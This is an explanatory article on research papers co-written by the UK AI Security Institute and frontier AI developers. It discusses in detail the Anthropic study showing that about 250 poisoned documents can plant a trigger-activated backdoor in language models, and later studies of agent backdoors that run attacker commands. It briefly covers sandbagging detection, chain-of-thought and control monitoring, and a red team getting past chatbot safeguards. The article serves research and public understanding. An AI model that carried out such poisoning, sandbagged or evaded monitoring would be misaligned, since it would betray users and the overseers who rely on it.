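# Research papers co-authored by the UK AI Security Institute and frontier AI developers

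## The institute, the developers and what counts as a joint paper

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the British government that tests advanced AI models, often before their public release, and tells ministers what risks it finds. Its staff also write research papers, some with co-authors at the AI developers Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory; and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. In the best-known of these joint papers, published in October 2025, AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, reported that about 250 documents planted in training data can give language models of very different sizes a hidden behaviour.

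Public-sector scientists write papers with industry in many fields, including medicine. AISI's position is unusual because it examines the products of the companies its staff write with and has no legal power to make those companies cooperate. To work out who chose a question or who could have stopped a paper, readers therefore need to know what sort of body AISI is and which papers it wrote with a developer.

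### A research body without legal powers

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the institute in November 2023 at an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. A New York Times report that The Indian Express reprinted in 2026 traces the idea to a meeting at 10 Downing Street earlier in 2023 between Sunak and the heads of three companies whose models the institute now tests: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled them saying that the pace of development surprised even them.

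The institute began as the AI Safety Institute, and the government renamed it in February 2025. According to *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025), a note from techUK, the trade association of the British technology industry, the new name came with a stronger focus on security risks, including risks to national security. A research agenda followed on 6 May 2025.

Ministers created the institute without an Act of Parliament. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on weaknesses in the governance of AI, argues that this weakens the institute's legitimacy, as does a mandate that changed twice in 15 months. The paper also identifies a gap that matters more for research, which is that nobody is required to tell Parliament or the public when a company refuses to let AISI see a model before release. The public record therefore shows the cases in which companies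 agreed, but outsiders cannot tell how often they refused.

Unlike a medicines regulator, AISI cannot license or ban products, or demand the data behind them. Its researchers receive no information about how companies train their leading models, according to the New York Times report. AISI has access by agreement, and in a September 2025 post it described its work on model security with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary collaborations.

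AI companies voluntarily give AISI access to their models and use its findings to strengthen their products. The institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. Its red team (staff who attack a system to find its weak points) recently took about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot and obtain hacking advice. When Anthropic decided in April 2026 not to release its Mythos model to the public, AISI was the only government body outside the United States that got to test it, and it published its findings six days after the announcement. Anthropic was free to refuse this access.

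The position had not changed by the end of 2026. Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned a committee of MPs on 30 November that AI could soon develop with little human involvement. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says he asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. He announced no power to compel them.

A researcher who writes a paper with a company's staff may learn something about how the company trains its models, which testing a finished model from outside does not reveal. How much a researcher learns while working on a particular paper varies with what the company contributed.

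### Staff, money and the department in charge

The AI Security Institute says it has £66 million in funding per financial year and more than 100 technical staff. The New York Times reported roughly 100 employees in total, but that is probably a rounded count of the technical staff, since AISI also has policy, operations and strategy teams. By either count, the institute has grown quickly since May 2024, when it reported a little over 30 researchers.

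The £66 million is an annual sum. The New York Times reports that the government is backing the institute with £360 million but does not give the period. At £66 million a year, that would last about five and a half years. As a rough check, an Associated Press story of 30 November 2026, WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), puts the budget of AISI's American counterpart at about $10 million a year, or one-eighth of AISI's. That implies AISI's budget is about $80 million, close to £66 million at the exchange rate the New York Times used.

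The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, an AFP report from just before the October 2026 Budget, reported an additional £120 million for AISI, and Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) confirms that the chancellor included it in the Budget. Neither gives the period over which the government will spend the money, so it cannot simply be added to the annual figure.

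Many of the senior staff have worked for the developers. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, worked at OpenAI and then Google DeepMind before joining the institute. Jade Leung, the longtime chief technology officer, led the governance team at OpenAI. Ian Hogarth, the chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined the institute. Staff moves between the developers and the institute affect what counts as a joint paper, because someone who changes employer halfway through a project can turn a company paper into a joint one.

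Sources disagree about which government department houses AISI. In July 2026 the government broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet first published on 22 July, announced that responsibility for AISI would move to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. The UK government's page *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* now records that DSIT existed until 2026 and that three departments, including the Cabinet Office, took over its work. On AISI's website, however, the AI Security Institute home page calls it a directorate of DSIT, and the footer of a page dated 30 November 2026, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, still describes it as a research organisation within the department.

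The institute was therefore part of the Cabinet Office at the end of 2026. The Cabinet Office published *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) in September, which also supports this. The institute's website was out of date. It still listed Adam Beaumont as interim director and Leung as chief technology officer, although Leung gave up that post at the end of September, and Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell signed the November letter as directors. The fact sheet gives no date for the transfer. Papers and agreements from before the summer of 2026 may name DSIT, but the change of department does not affect their authorship.

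### Some technical terms

A language model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. A modern model has billions of them. A developer starts with more or less random values and trains the model on text, which the training program splits into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. The model repeatedly estimates which token comes next. After each batch of estimates, the program adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability the model gives to the actual next token.

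Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of this process. The model trains on text that may run to trillions of tokens, much of it from the public web. It learns grammar, facts, programming languages and much else, including material that its developer might prefer it not to know. In later, smaller stages, usually called fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on chosen examples so that it follows instructions and declines certain requests.

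Training and testing a model both use compute, meaning the computing work or the hardware that does it. Researchers measure compute in arithmetic operations or in hours on specialised chips. Testing a finished model takes much less compute than pretraining a new one. An experiment that varies both the size of the model and the contents of its pretraining text requires pretraining many models.

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and train it further, so researchers can study it without asking permission. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters on its own servers and lets outsiders send the model questions. Researchers need the developer's cooperation if they want more than the model's ordinary answers, for instance a version without safeguards or access to its internal computations.

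Most papers in this field first appear as preprints, full texts that authors post online before any journal or conference has reviewed them. Authors can later post a corrected version. Author lists and affiliations sometimes change between versions, so anyone counting joint papers has to choose which version to use.

A memorandum of understanding (MoU) is a written statement of how a government and a company intend to work together. It is usually not legally binding. AISI announced a research MoU with Google DeepMind in December 2025. An MoU may set out subjects for joint research and confidentiality terms, but it does not by itself lead to a paper, and two organisations can write papers together without one.

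### The definition

A joint paper is a research paper with at least one author affiliated with AISI and at least one author affiliated with a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The two must be different people.

Author affiliations are a practical basis for identifying joint papers because nearly every paper prints them on the first page, where any reader can check them. A definition could instead depend on who paid for the work, whether a formal agreement covered it, or whether the parties called it a collaboration, but that information is often not public. Counting by affiliation is crude, since a paper on which one company scientist gave advice counts the same as one on which the company ran half the experiments. Contribution statements, where authors supply them, can correct for this, but only after the list of papers has been compiled.

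A paper must have a developer among its authors to count as joint. This excludes AISI's own test reports, which study a company's model but are not written by the company's staff. Over two years the institute has published findings on models including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI's o1 and GPT-5.5. AISI carried out the 2024 tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 jointly with its American counterpart, but that is another government body, not a developer.

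Similarly, a system card does not count as a joint research paper, even if AISI contributed to it. A system card is the document in which a company describes a new model, the tests it ran and the precautions it took. Some cards include a passage on AISI's findings. The company writes and publishes the card and decides on its wording, so including it would distort any count of research papers.

AISI also writes many papers with universities and non-profit organisations, and these do not qualify. They include its experiments on how chatbots change people's political opinions, published in *Science* in December 2025, and its study of pretraining data filtering with EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that builds open-weight models. Papers with companies that are not frontier developers do not qualify either, such as the work on the cyber capabilities of language models that AISI published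 with Irregular, a security firm, in early 2026.

Papers and reports involving many institutions are harder to classify. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reviews the evidence on AI risk for governments. Staff at AISI and Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, formed its secretariat, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft were among the industry reviewers. Organising the work and commenting on a draft are not authorship, so the report is not a joint paper.

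A position paper with dozens of named authors argues for a view or a policy, and its authors need not have done any research together. Some may have done little more than read a draft and agree to it. The paper still meets the definition if people from AISI and from a developer are among its authors. Excluding it would require judging how much each person contributed, which the definition avoids. It is sensible to include such papers and mark them as position papers, so that readers don't mistake them for joint research.

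### Hard cases

Several AISI researchers also work at a university, and Yarin Gal, who co-wrote the poisoning study, is a professor at Oxford. Such a person counts as an AISI author if the paper lists AISI among their affiliations. Since the autumn of 2026, Leung has been vice-chair of AISI and, part-time, a visiting fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution. A paper that she signed only as a Stanford fellow would not be an AISI paper by this rule.

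One author who lists both AISI and a developer, for example during a secondment, is not enough to make a paper joint. The definition requires two different people, because one scientist with two employers does not amount to two organisations working together.

Authors who change employers are harder to classify. Research takes months, and a paper may come out after an author has moved from a company to AISI or the other way round. If the paper states where the author did the work, that organisation counts as the author's affiliation. Otherwise, the affiliation listed on the first public version counts.

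Irving's work on debate is a good example. Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors, in which two systems argue opposite sides of a question and a weaker judge decides between them. In November 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras released *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind. In June 2025 the same three people released a sequel, by which time Irving was at AISI. The first is a company paper, but the sequel is a joint paper because a government body was then paying Irving, although nothing about the science had changed.

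Sometimes a company gives AISI access to a model but contributes no author. AISI could not have evaluated Claude Mythos Preview without Anthropic, but the evaluation is still not a joint paper. In such cases the definition is least useful for judging dependence, because a paper with no company author may rely on the company more heavily than one with three. Authorship therefore decides only which papers are on the list, and who supplied the models, data and machines has to be established separately for each one.

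Funding alone does not qualify a paper. AISI runs the Alignment Project, a grant programme whose partners include AI companies. In February 2026 it announced 60 funded projects and a total of £27 million. Company money may influence the research agenda by affecting which proposals succeed, but a grant-funded paper written only by academics does not count as joint work, even if Anthropic or OpenAI contributed to the fund. The paper qualifies if its authors include both an AISI researcher and a company employee.

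The term "frontier developer" is somewhat imprecise. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI clearly qualify, and Meta is hard to leave out. Microsoft, which announced a partnership with AISI in May 2026, is a less clear case because it trains its own models but is better known for distributing OpenAI's. ElevenLabs, a voice-AI company that became a partner in February 2026, does not qualify because it makes specialised systems.

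### The papers

Five papers meet the definition.

| First public version | Title | Developer | AISI authors | Developer authors | Other authors | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* | Google DeepMind | 1 | 2 | 0 | Theory |
| July 2025 | *Chain of Thought Monitorability* | Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta | 6 | 23 | 12 | Position paper |
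| October 2025 | *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* | Anthropic | 4 | 3 | 6 | Experiment |
| December 2025 | *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* | Anthropic | Most of 13 | 1 | At least 1 | Experiment |
| December 2025 | *Practical Challenges of Control Monitoring in Frontier AI Deployments* | Google DeepMind | 4 | 3 | 0 | Analysis |

The author counts are the least certain part of the table, especially for the two papers of December 2025. The split between organisations for those papers could be off by one or two because people were changing jobs around the time of publication.

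The debate paper is pure theory and has received little public attention. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, a review of two years' work by Google DeepMind's main AI safety team, explain the problem it addresses. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into many hard ones and hide a flaw among them. The honest opponent knows the argument is wrong but cannot say where, so the judge has no basis for a decision. In the new scheme, the opponent instead assigns a probability to each claim, and the dishonest debater must identify an unreasonable probability. The dishonest debater cannot do this either, because the flaw is too well hidden for anyone to find. The paper's argument is mathematical and concerns idealised debaters, and the work did not require a company's models or computers.

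*Chain of Thought Monitorability* belongs on the list because six of its 41 authors were at AISI, including Tomek Korbak, one of the two lead authors. Google DeepMind had 11, OpenAI six, Anthropic five and Meta one, and the other 12 came from universities, non-profits and smaller companies. Its inclusion was initially in doubt because Shah and Farquhar write that their team co-authored it with various other organisations but do not name them. The paper argues that developers should preserve their ability to read the reasoning that models write out before they answer. It is a position paper, so the caution that applies to all such papers applies here.

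The other doubtful candidate was the study of control monitoring that Shah and Farquhar mention as a collaboration with AISI. Collaboration does not always mean joint authorship, but this paper has authors from both organisations. It discusses practical difficulties developers face when monitoring AI agents in real use.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* compares ten methods of detecting sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance in a test. AISI announced the paper as its own work, and it meets the definition of a joint paper only because one author, Samuel Marks, is from Anthropic. If the five papers are used to measure how closely AISI and the developers work together, this one should count for little.

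The poisoning study is the only experiment on the list with more than one author from any one developer. Six of its 13 authors were at the Alan Turing Institute, more than at either AISI or Anthropic. Irving co-wrote three of the five papers, all with people at Google DeepMind, his former employer. This may only reflect people continuing to work with colleagues they know, and five papers are too few to infer a policy.

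Three lists supplied most of the candidates: AISI's blog, with posts up to 26 October 2026; AISI's publications page, with entries from October 2024 to 8 June 2026; and Shah and Farquhar's summary of work at Google DeepMind. Each could miss joint papers. Only the blog's post on poisoning introduces a study as work with a frontier developer, so anyone who relied on the blog's descriptions would have found one paper out of five. The Google DeepMind summary covers one team in a large company. That team also advised more than 70 outside pieces of work in two years, which it lists elsewhere, and an AISI researcher could have co-written any of them. Anthropic and OpenAI have no equivalent summary that the table could draw on, so it could easily omit a paper that only they announced and that had an AISI scientist in the middle of a long author list. Preprint servers are little help in finding such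 papers, because they index names and titles far more reliably than employers.

The table has no entry for 2026, probably because the lists are incomplete. AISI signed its research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and announced the one with Microsoft in May 2026. Papers from either agreement would take months to appear, and the institute's publications page stops in June.

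## The data poisoning study with Anthropic

In data poisoning, an attacker plants documents in a model's training data. This can give the model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular phrase, called the trigger. Because anyone can publish on the public web, an outsider could in principle do this without access to the developer's computers. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., October 2025) reports that the attack took about the same small number of documents for every model trained in the study, which most researchers had not expected.

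### Why large models looked safer

Earlier researchers usually measured poison as a share of the training data. In 2024 Yiming Zhang and colleagues showed that an attacker who controls 0.1% of the pretraining text can plant several kinds of backdoor, and that figure became a common reference point. However, they trained models of every size on the same amount of text, whereas developers train larger models on more text.

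If an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the training data, larger models are harder to attack because they train on more data. At 0.1%, an attacker would need 12 million poisoned tokens for a model with 600 million parameters trained on 12 billion tokens. For a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens, the attacker would need 260 million, or about 155,000 documents of the length used in the joint study. The leading commercial models train on trillions of tokens, so an attacker would have to write millions of documents and get all of them into the training set.

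Some attackers might still be able to poison a fixed percentage of a model's training data. Nicholas Carlini, who later co-wrote the joint study, estimated with colleagues in 2023 that someone could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, or roughly 0.27% of a typical pretraining dataset. But this depends on one very widely copied source. The percentage assumption made poisoning a large model look almost impossible for someone who could only publish their own web pages.

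### The main experiment

The team pretrained models with 600M, 2B, 7B and 13B parameters. Each model trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues recommended in 2022 as the best use of a fixed amount of compute. The 13B model therefore trained on more than 20 times as much text as the 600M model, just as developers train larger models on more text in practice.

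The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then gibberish. A model that learned the pattern would write normally until the trigger appeared and produce gibberish afterwards. Researchers call this a denial-of-service attack because it makes the model useless whenever the trigger appears, for example on a web page the model is reading. According to Anthropic, the team chose gibberish because success is easy to measure and can be seen in a model that has had no training after pretraining. Researchers can reliably detect many other backdoors, such as one that makes a model write insecure code, only after fine-tuning the model for the task.

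The team trained models of four sizes with three doses of poison, making 12 configurations. The larger models were also trained on more text, so two effects could cancel out. Larger models might learn a rare pattern from fewer examples, while the extra clean text dilutes the poison. To separate these effects, the team also trained the 600M and 2B models on half and double the usual amount of text, which added another 12 configurations. They ran each configuration three times with different random seeds, which set a model's starting parameters and other chance elements of training, for a total of 72 models.

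To measure gibberish the researchers used perplexity, which is high when a model finds a text improbable. If the model gives the tokens of a text the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

perplexity = exp[−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N].

The team had each model continue 300 clean text excerpts with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. A perplexity of 50 is equivalent to guessing among 50 equally likely tokens. The team treated a rise of more than 50 as clear degradation. Without the trigger, perplexity stayed below about 50 in the smallest models and below about 30 in the largest.

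This measure is the average damage across the excerpts. It doesn't show the proportion of prompts on which the trigger worked, and a few extremely garbled outputs could raise the average a good deal.

### What the 72 models showed

With 100 poisoned documents, the attack did not reliably work at any model size. With 250 or 500 it worked at every size, and with 500 it worked earlier in training. The table shows that the percentage of training data that was poisoned explains little about whether the attack worked. It assumes about 1,680 tokens per poisoned document, the average implied by Anthropic's figure of 420,000 tokens for 250 documents. The last column gives approximate readings from Anthropic's published chart.

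| Model size | Clean training text | Documents needed for 0.1% | Share made up by 250 documents | Rise in perplexity late in training, 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600M | 12 billion tokens | 7,100 | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2B | 40 billion tokens | 24,000 | 0.001% | 410 to 520 |
| 7B | 140 billion tokens | 83,000 | 0.0003% | 400 to 500 |
| 13B | 260 billion tokens | 155,000 | 0.00016% | 400 to 500 |

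Poison made up 420,000 of the 13B model's 260 billion training tokens, or about one in 620,000. It was 22 times as concentrated in the 600M model's training data, yet that model was the least affected. The count of poisoned tokens is approximate. Anthropic's description of how the team built the documents implies an average length closer to 800 tokens, which would halve every percentage in the table, and Anthropic does not explain the difference. The comparison between model sizes would not change.

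Anthropic's charts also show when each model learned the backdoor. The poisoned documents were at random positions in the training data, so a model halfway through training had trained on about half of them. The 7B and 13B models behaved normally until they had trained on roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and then their output after the trigger deteriorated quickly. A run with 500 poisoned documents reaches that count a quarter of the way through training and a run with 250 reaches it halfway through, which is about when the charts show the deterioration starting. A run with 100 ends too early for the model to learn the backdoor.

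The change came after 100 to 200 poisoned documents for the 2B model and after 150 to 250 for the 600M model. Halving or doubling the clean text did not noticeably move these points. This is the study's best evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters, because model size stays fixed and only the amount of clean text changes. However, the test covers only a fourfold range of clean text and only the two smaller models.

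A plausible explanation is that the trigger hardly ever occurs in ordinary text, so clean documents do little to strengthen or undo the association. The experiment did not test this.

According to Anthropic's post, model size does not matter for poisoning success. This is fair for the runs with 500 documents, where the four curves mostly overlap and end between about 355 and 460. It is less accurate for 250 documents. There, the poisoning took effect first in the 2B model, at about 45% of training, then in the two largest models at 55 to 60%. It took effect in the 600M model only at about 75%, and that model ended with about half the damage. Three runs per configuration are too few to say much about the order of the larger models. But the smallest model seemed to need more poison than the rest, which is the opposite of what the percentage assumption predicts.

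### Language switching and fine-tuning

The team then ran experiments that needed less compute, so they could vary things that were impractical to vary in full pretraining runs. They took copies of Pythia 6.9B, an open-weight model from EleutherAI, saved at several points in its original training, and continued training them with poisoned text mixed in. In these experiments, the backdoor made the model switch from English to German after the trigger.

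The researchers used a switch to German as a stand-in for a more harmful backdoor. They would have preferred one that makes a model comply with dangerous requests, but a model that has only been pretrained will continue harmful text with more harmful text anyway, so the backdoor would have no refusals to bypass. An unprompted change of language is abnormal at every stage of training, and a program can check for it. It is also slightly more demanding than gibberish, because the model has to keep writing coherently in German.

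In one test, the researchers took copies of the model saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its 143,000 training batches and trained each copy on batches made up entirely of poisoned text. All three learned the backdoor after about four batches, even though the last had seen about four times as much clean text as the first. Each batch held 1,024 samples, so this took about 4,100 poisoned samples, far more than 250. The two numbers are not directly comparable, partly because the team also found that each poisoned sample has less effect when a batch contains many of them. They suspect that the number of training steps containing poison matters as well as the number of samples. The 250 figure therefore applies to one backdoor under one arrangement of the data, and other set-ups have other thresholds.

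They also poisoned the last of these copies with five batches, then trained it on clean text for the rest of the original schedule. The backdoor faded slowly. The model scored within one percentage point of an unpoisoned copy on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, so an ordinary capability test would not have exposed the backdoor.

For fine-tuning, the researchers used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's open-weight chat model, and GPT-3.5-turbo, a closed OpenAI model that customers can pay to fine-tune. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered prompts on which the model shows the planted behaviour. They trained the Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present, and varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples. The success rate depended on the number of poisoned samples, and the amount of clean data barely affected it. GPT-3.5-turbo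 showed the same pattern, both for harmful requests and for switching to German. In the German experiments, 50 to 90 poisoned samples were enough to raise the success rate above 80% with full datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 samples.

The team fitted formulas to these results. For GPT-3.5-turbo the fit was

success rate ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^β),

where n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned samples. Solving for β shows that the number needed for a given success rate grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of n, which is extremely slow growth. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 samples raises the number needed for 80% success by only about 17%. The formula for the Pythia runs does not contain n at all. This is why the title says "near-constant". The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same points, so it would be a mistake to use these to predict what happens at a thousand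 times the scale.

Training settings affected the attack much more than the amount of clean data did. When the team lowered the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, to a sixteenth of its highest value, the number of poisoned samples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. Poisoned samples worked best when spread evenly through fine-tuning. When they all came at the start, enough clean fine-tuning afterwards removed the backdoor almost completely. An attacker who plants documents on the web cannot control the learning rate or the order of the data.

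### How far the result reaches

The main experiment used only three doses, so the final results can only place the threshold between 100 and 250 documents. If a 600M model needed 110 documents and a 13B model needed 240, the requirement would have more than doubled with model size, and the final results would have looked the same. The learning curves make this unlikely, since the large models learned the backdoor earlier, but testing several doses between 100 and 250 would have settled the question.

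The study leaves a larger gap above 13B parameters. Clean training text in the main comparison ranges from 12 to 260 billion tokens, a factor of about 22. A training set of 10 trillion tokens would be another 38 times as large, and 250 documents would make up about 0.000004% of it. The trend may well continue, since nothing in the data suggests otherwise, but Anthropic calls this unclear. In their discussion, Souly and colleagues go further and conclude that poisoning becomes easier as models grow, because a larger dataset offers more places to plant documents while the attacker still needs the same number. That follows if the number stays constant, which remains an extrapolation for the models people actually use.

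The harm in the main experiment was also mild, since users notice at once when a model prints nonsense. An attacker would gain more from a model that leaks data or inserts a security hole into code, but Anthropic's post says that earlier researchers found such backdoors harder to plant than denial-of-service attacks like this one. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a paper on hidden compromises in AI agents, also criticizes the study for testing a mild harm and adds that the largest model tested was much smaller than the leading ones. It seems right to conclude, as that paper does, that the study makes poisoning of the data supply more plausible but doesn't prove that 250 documents could install a complex data-theft routine in a frontier model.

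Finally, the researchers put the poisoned documents straight into the training set. A real attacker has to get them past a web crawler, the removal of duplicates and the developer's quality filters, and long stretches of random text are probably among the easier things to filter out. Anthropic argues that getting documents into the training set was always the attacker's main difficulty, more than the number of documents needed. Filters are still useful even if the number is what matters. If a filter catches 90% of poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 to get through has to plant 2,500, which is more work but still far fewer than 155,000.

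### Whether the backdoor survives later training

Before release, a developer puts a model through post-training, meaning fine-tuning and any other stages that follow pretraining. A backdoor that disappears during post-training does little harm to users of the released model. The paper seems to contradict itself on whether backdoors persist. In the discussion, the researchers write that they have not assessed how likely backdoors are to persist through realistic post-training. In an appendix on related work, they write that their pretraining attacks do not persist through post-training, citing a test of their own.

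The test is much narrower than that sentence suggests. The team took the models with the German backdoor and built a small "simulated alignment" dataset in which users ask questions in German and the assistant answers in English. German output stood in for harmful output, so training a model to answer in English stood in for safety training. For Pythia, 250 training steps on this data cut the backdoor's success rate to almost zero, whether or not the researchers had first taught the model to follow instructions. For GPT-3.5-turbo, which they had poisoned during fine-tuning, 50 to 100 of these samples greatly weakened the backdoor, and 100 or more cut its success rate below 30% without removing it entirely.

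The statement in the discussion is more accurate than the one in the appendix, which is too broad given what the team tested. They did not run the gibberish backdoor, the one in the 72 models, through any post-training. In the post-training they did run, they used only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and none of the reinforcement learning that developers now rely on. They also trained directly against the planted behaviour. A developer has no reason to do that for a backdoor it doesn't know about, although ordinary safety training would also train against a backdoor that produces harmful answers. This narrow test gave evidence against persistence, but the team did not run a realistic one.

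Earlier research does not settle the question either. Zhang and colleagues found that denial-of-service backdoors survived two standard kinds of post-training, while backdoors that unlock harmful answers mostly did not. Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2024 that backdoors persist more often in larger models, but they planted theirs by fine-tuning a finished model.

### Reception and later experiments

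Some early accounts of the study claimed more than its experiments support. heise online's *Data Poison in LLMs*, a German technology news report, said that the study "refutes an old security assumption". *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a short notice from the Oxford group of two of the study's co-authors, Davies and Gal, says that 250 documents can plant a backdoor regardless of model size or training data volume, but does not mention that the experiments only covered models of up to 13B parameters. The AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* is more careful. It gives the range of model sizes and says that attacks "could be more feasible than previously believed".

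Researchers now routinely cite the 250-document figure. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, calls it a key finding and says that the 2025 International AI Safety Report highlights it. The main 2025 edition of that report came out in January, nine months before the study, so the claim must refer to a later update or be wrong.

A year after publication, no journal or conference appears to have accepted the paper. Gal's group still listed it as a preprint in August 2026, as did two of the paper's authors in October. Peer review would probably not change the numbers, but a reviewer might ask for the missing doses or a clearer statement about post-training.

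Carlini and Javier Rando, two of the three Anthropic authors, later tested a more dangerous backdoor with different colleagues, none from AISI. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then turned them into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. The backdoor made the agent run a command chosen by the attacker. The team poisoned only the pretraining text and used clean data for the supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning that followed.

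With 0.1% of the pretraining text poisoned, the backdoor survived all of this. In the version that worked best, the 4B agent ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the triggered prompts, compared with 51.9% for the 1.7B model and 13.1% for the 0.6B model. All three were trained on the same amount of text, so this is evidence that larger models are more vulnerable when data is held fixed, at least up to 4B. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, closer to the one in the joint study, the 4B model ran the command on only 10.5% of the triggered prompts.

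Hu and colleagues tried 250 documents in five runs across the three model sizes, and the attack succeeded on 0.0% of prompts every time. This is not quite a fair test of whether the joint study's 250-document result holds for serious backdoors. Judging by the percentages they report, their documents averaged about 200 tokens, so 250 of them contain about 50,000 tokens, roughly an eighth of the poison in the joint study. Their runs with 2,500 documents, about 500,000 tokens, are a better match in volume. The attack succeeded on 1.4% of prompts in the best of those runs, at 4B, and on 0.1% or less in the others.

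The same amount of poison therefore had almost no effect on a harder target. It is hard to tell whether the more complicated behaviour or the post-training made the target harder, even though the researchers measured success after every stage of training. In a 4B run with the rare trigger and the full 0.1% dose, the success rate was 0.2% straight after pretraining and 22.5% after supervised fine-tuning. The researchers explain that a model fresh from pretraining has not yet learned the conversation format used in the test, so a low score at that stage doesn't show that the model failed to learn the backdoor. Supervised fine-tuning may also both reveal a backdoor and weaken it. Later stages changed the rate only modestly. The small runs are also noisy. With 50,000 documents and the rare trigger, the success rate was 0.6% at 0.6B, 20.8% at 1.7B and 0.8% at 4B. The team ran each of these only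 once, and even at the full dose, repeated runs of the same 4B model ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%. The results don't establish whether the number of documents needed for a harmful backdoor stays constant as models grow, but they suggest that any such number is well above 250.

Fine-tuning experiments have mostly supported the idea that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, though the thresholds have differed. In *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors in agents that call software tools, researchers fine-tuned a 4B model 161 times with between 25 and 3,181 poisoned examples. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750, even when poisoned examples made up nearly half of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. The study compared number and share directly, and number was the better predictor of success. However, the amount of clean data varied only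 fourfold, and the threshold was about ten times the one the joint study found for GPT-3.5-turbo.

Other fine-tuning studies compared models of different sizes. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) studied adapters, small sets of extra parameters that people train and share in place of a whole model. A reliable backdoor took 23 poisoned examples at 1.5B parameters and 15 or fewer at 7B. *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark of targeted poisoning, tested 12 models from 2B to 32B and found no consistent relationship between size and vulnerability. Ten poisoned examples, 1% of the training set, produced an average success rate of 38.8%. Neither result suggests that size protects a model, and 32B is well above the joint study's limit, but fine-tuning a finished model on about a thousand examples is very different from pretraining one on hundreds of billions of tokens.

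The percentage of poisoned data still matters when the harm is a general loss of performance rather than a backdoor. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) studied how much worse a model predicts clean text when a fraction ε of its training tokens is corrupt. In their own pretraining runs, the relative rise in perplexity on clean text followed a power law, Δ ≈ C·ε^a, where C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. Diluting the poison with clean text therefore helps in this setting. An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything has to add more poison as the dataset grows, which may not be necessary to make it misbehave after a single phrase.

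## Pretraining data filtering: one study with a non-profit, one inside Anthropic

Pretraining data filtering removes documents from the training data before pretraining so that the model does not learn a dangerous subject. Two teams published experiments on it within eleven days of each other in August 2025. AISI wrote one paper with the non-profit EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, and Anthropic staff wrote the other. Neither was co-authored by AISI and a frontier developer.

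Researchers at EleutherAI, AISI and Oxford wrote the AISI study, with no co-author from a frontier developer. The University of Oxford's announcement of the results, *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks*, names the same three organisations. The study is sometimes mistaken for work with a frontier developer, understandably, because Anthropic published on the same question that month, and Xander Davies and Yarin Gal, who worked on the AISI study, later co-wrote the poisoning study with Anthropic.

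### How the AISI study filtered its data

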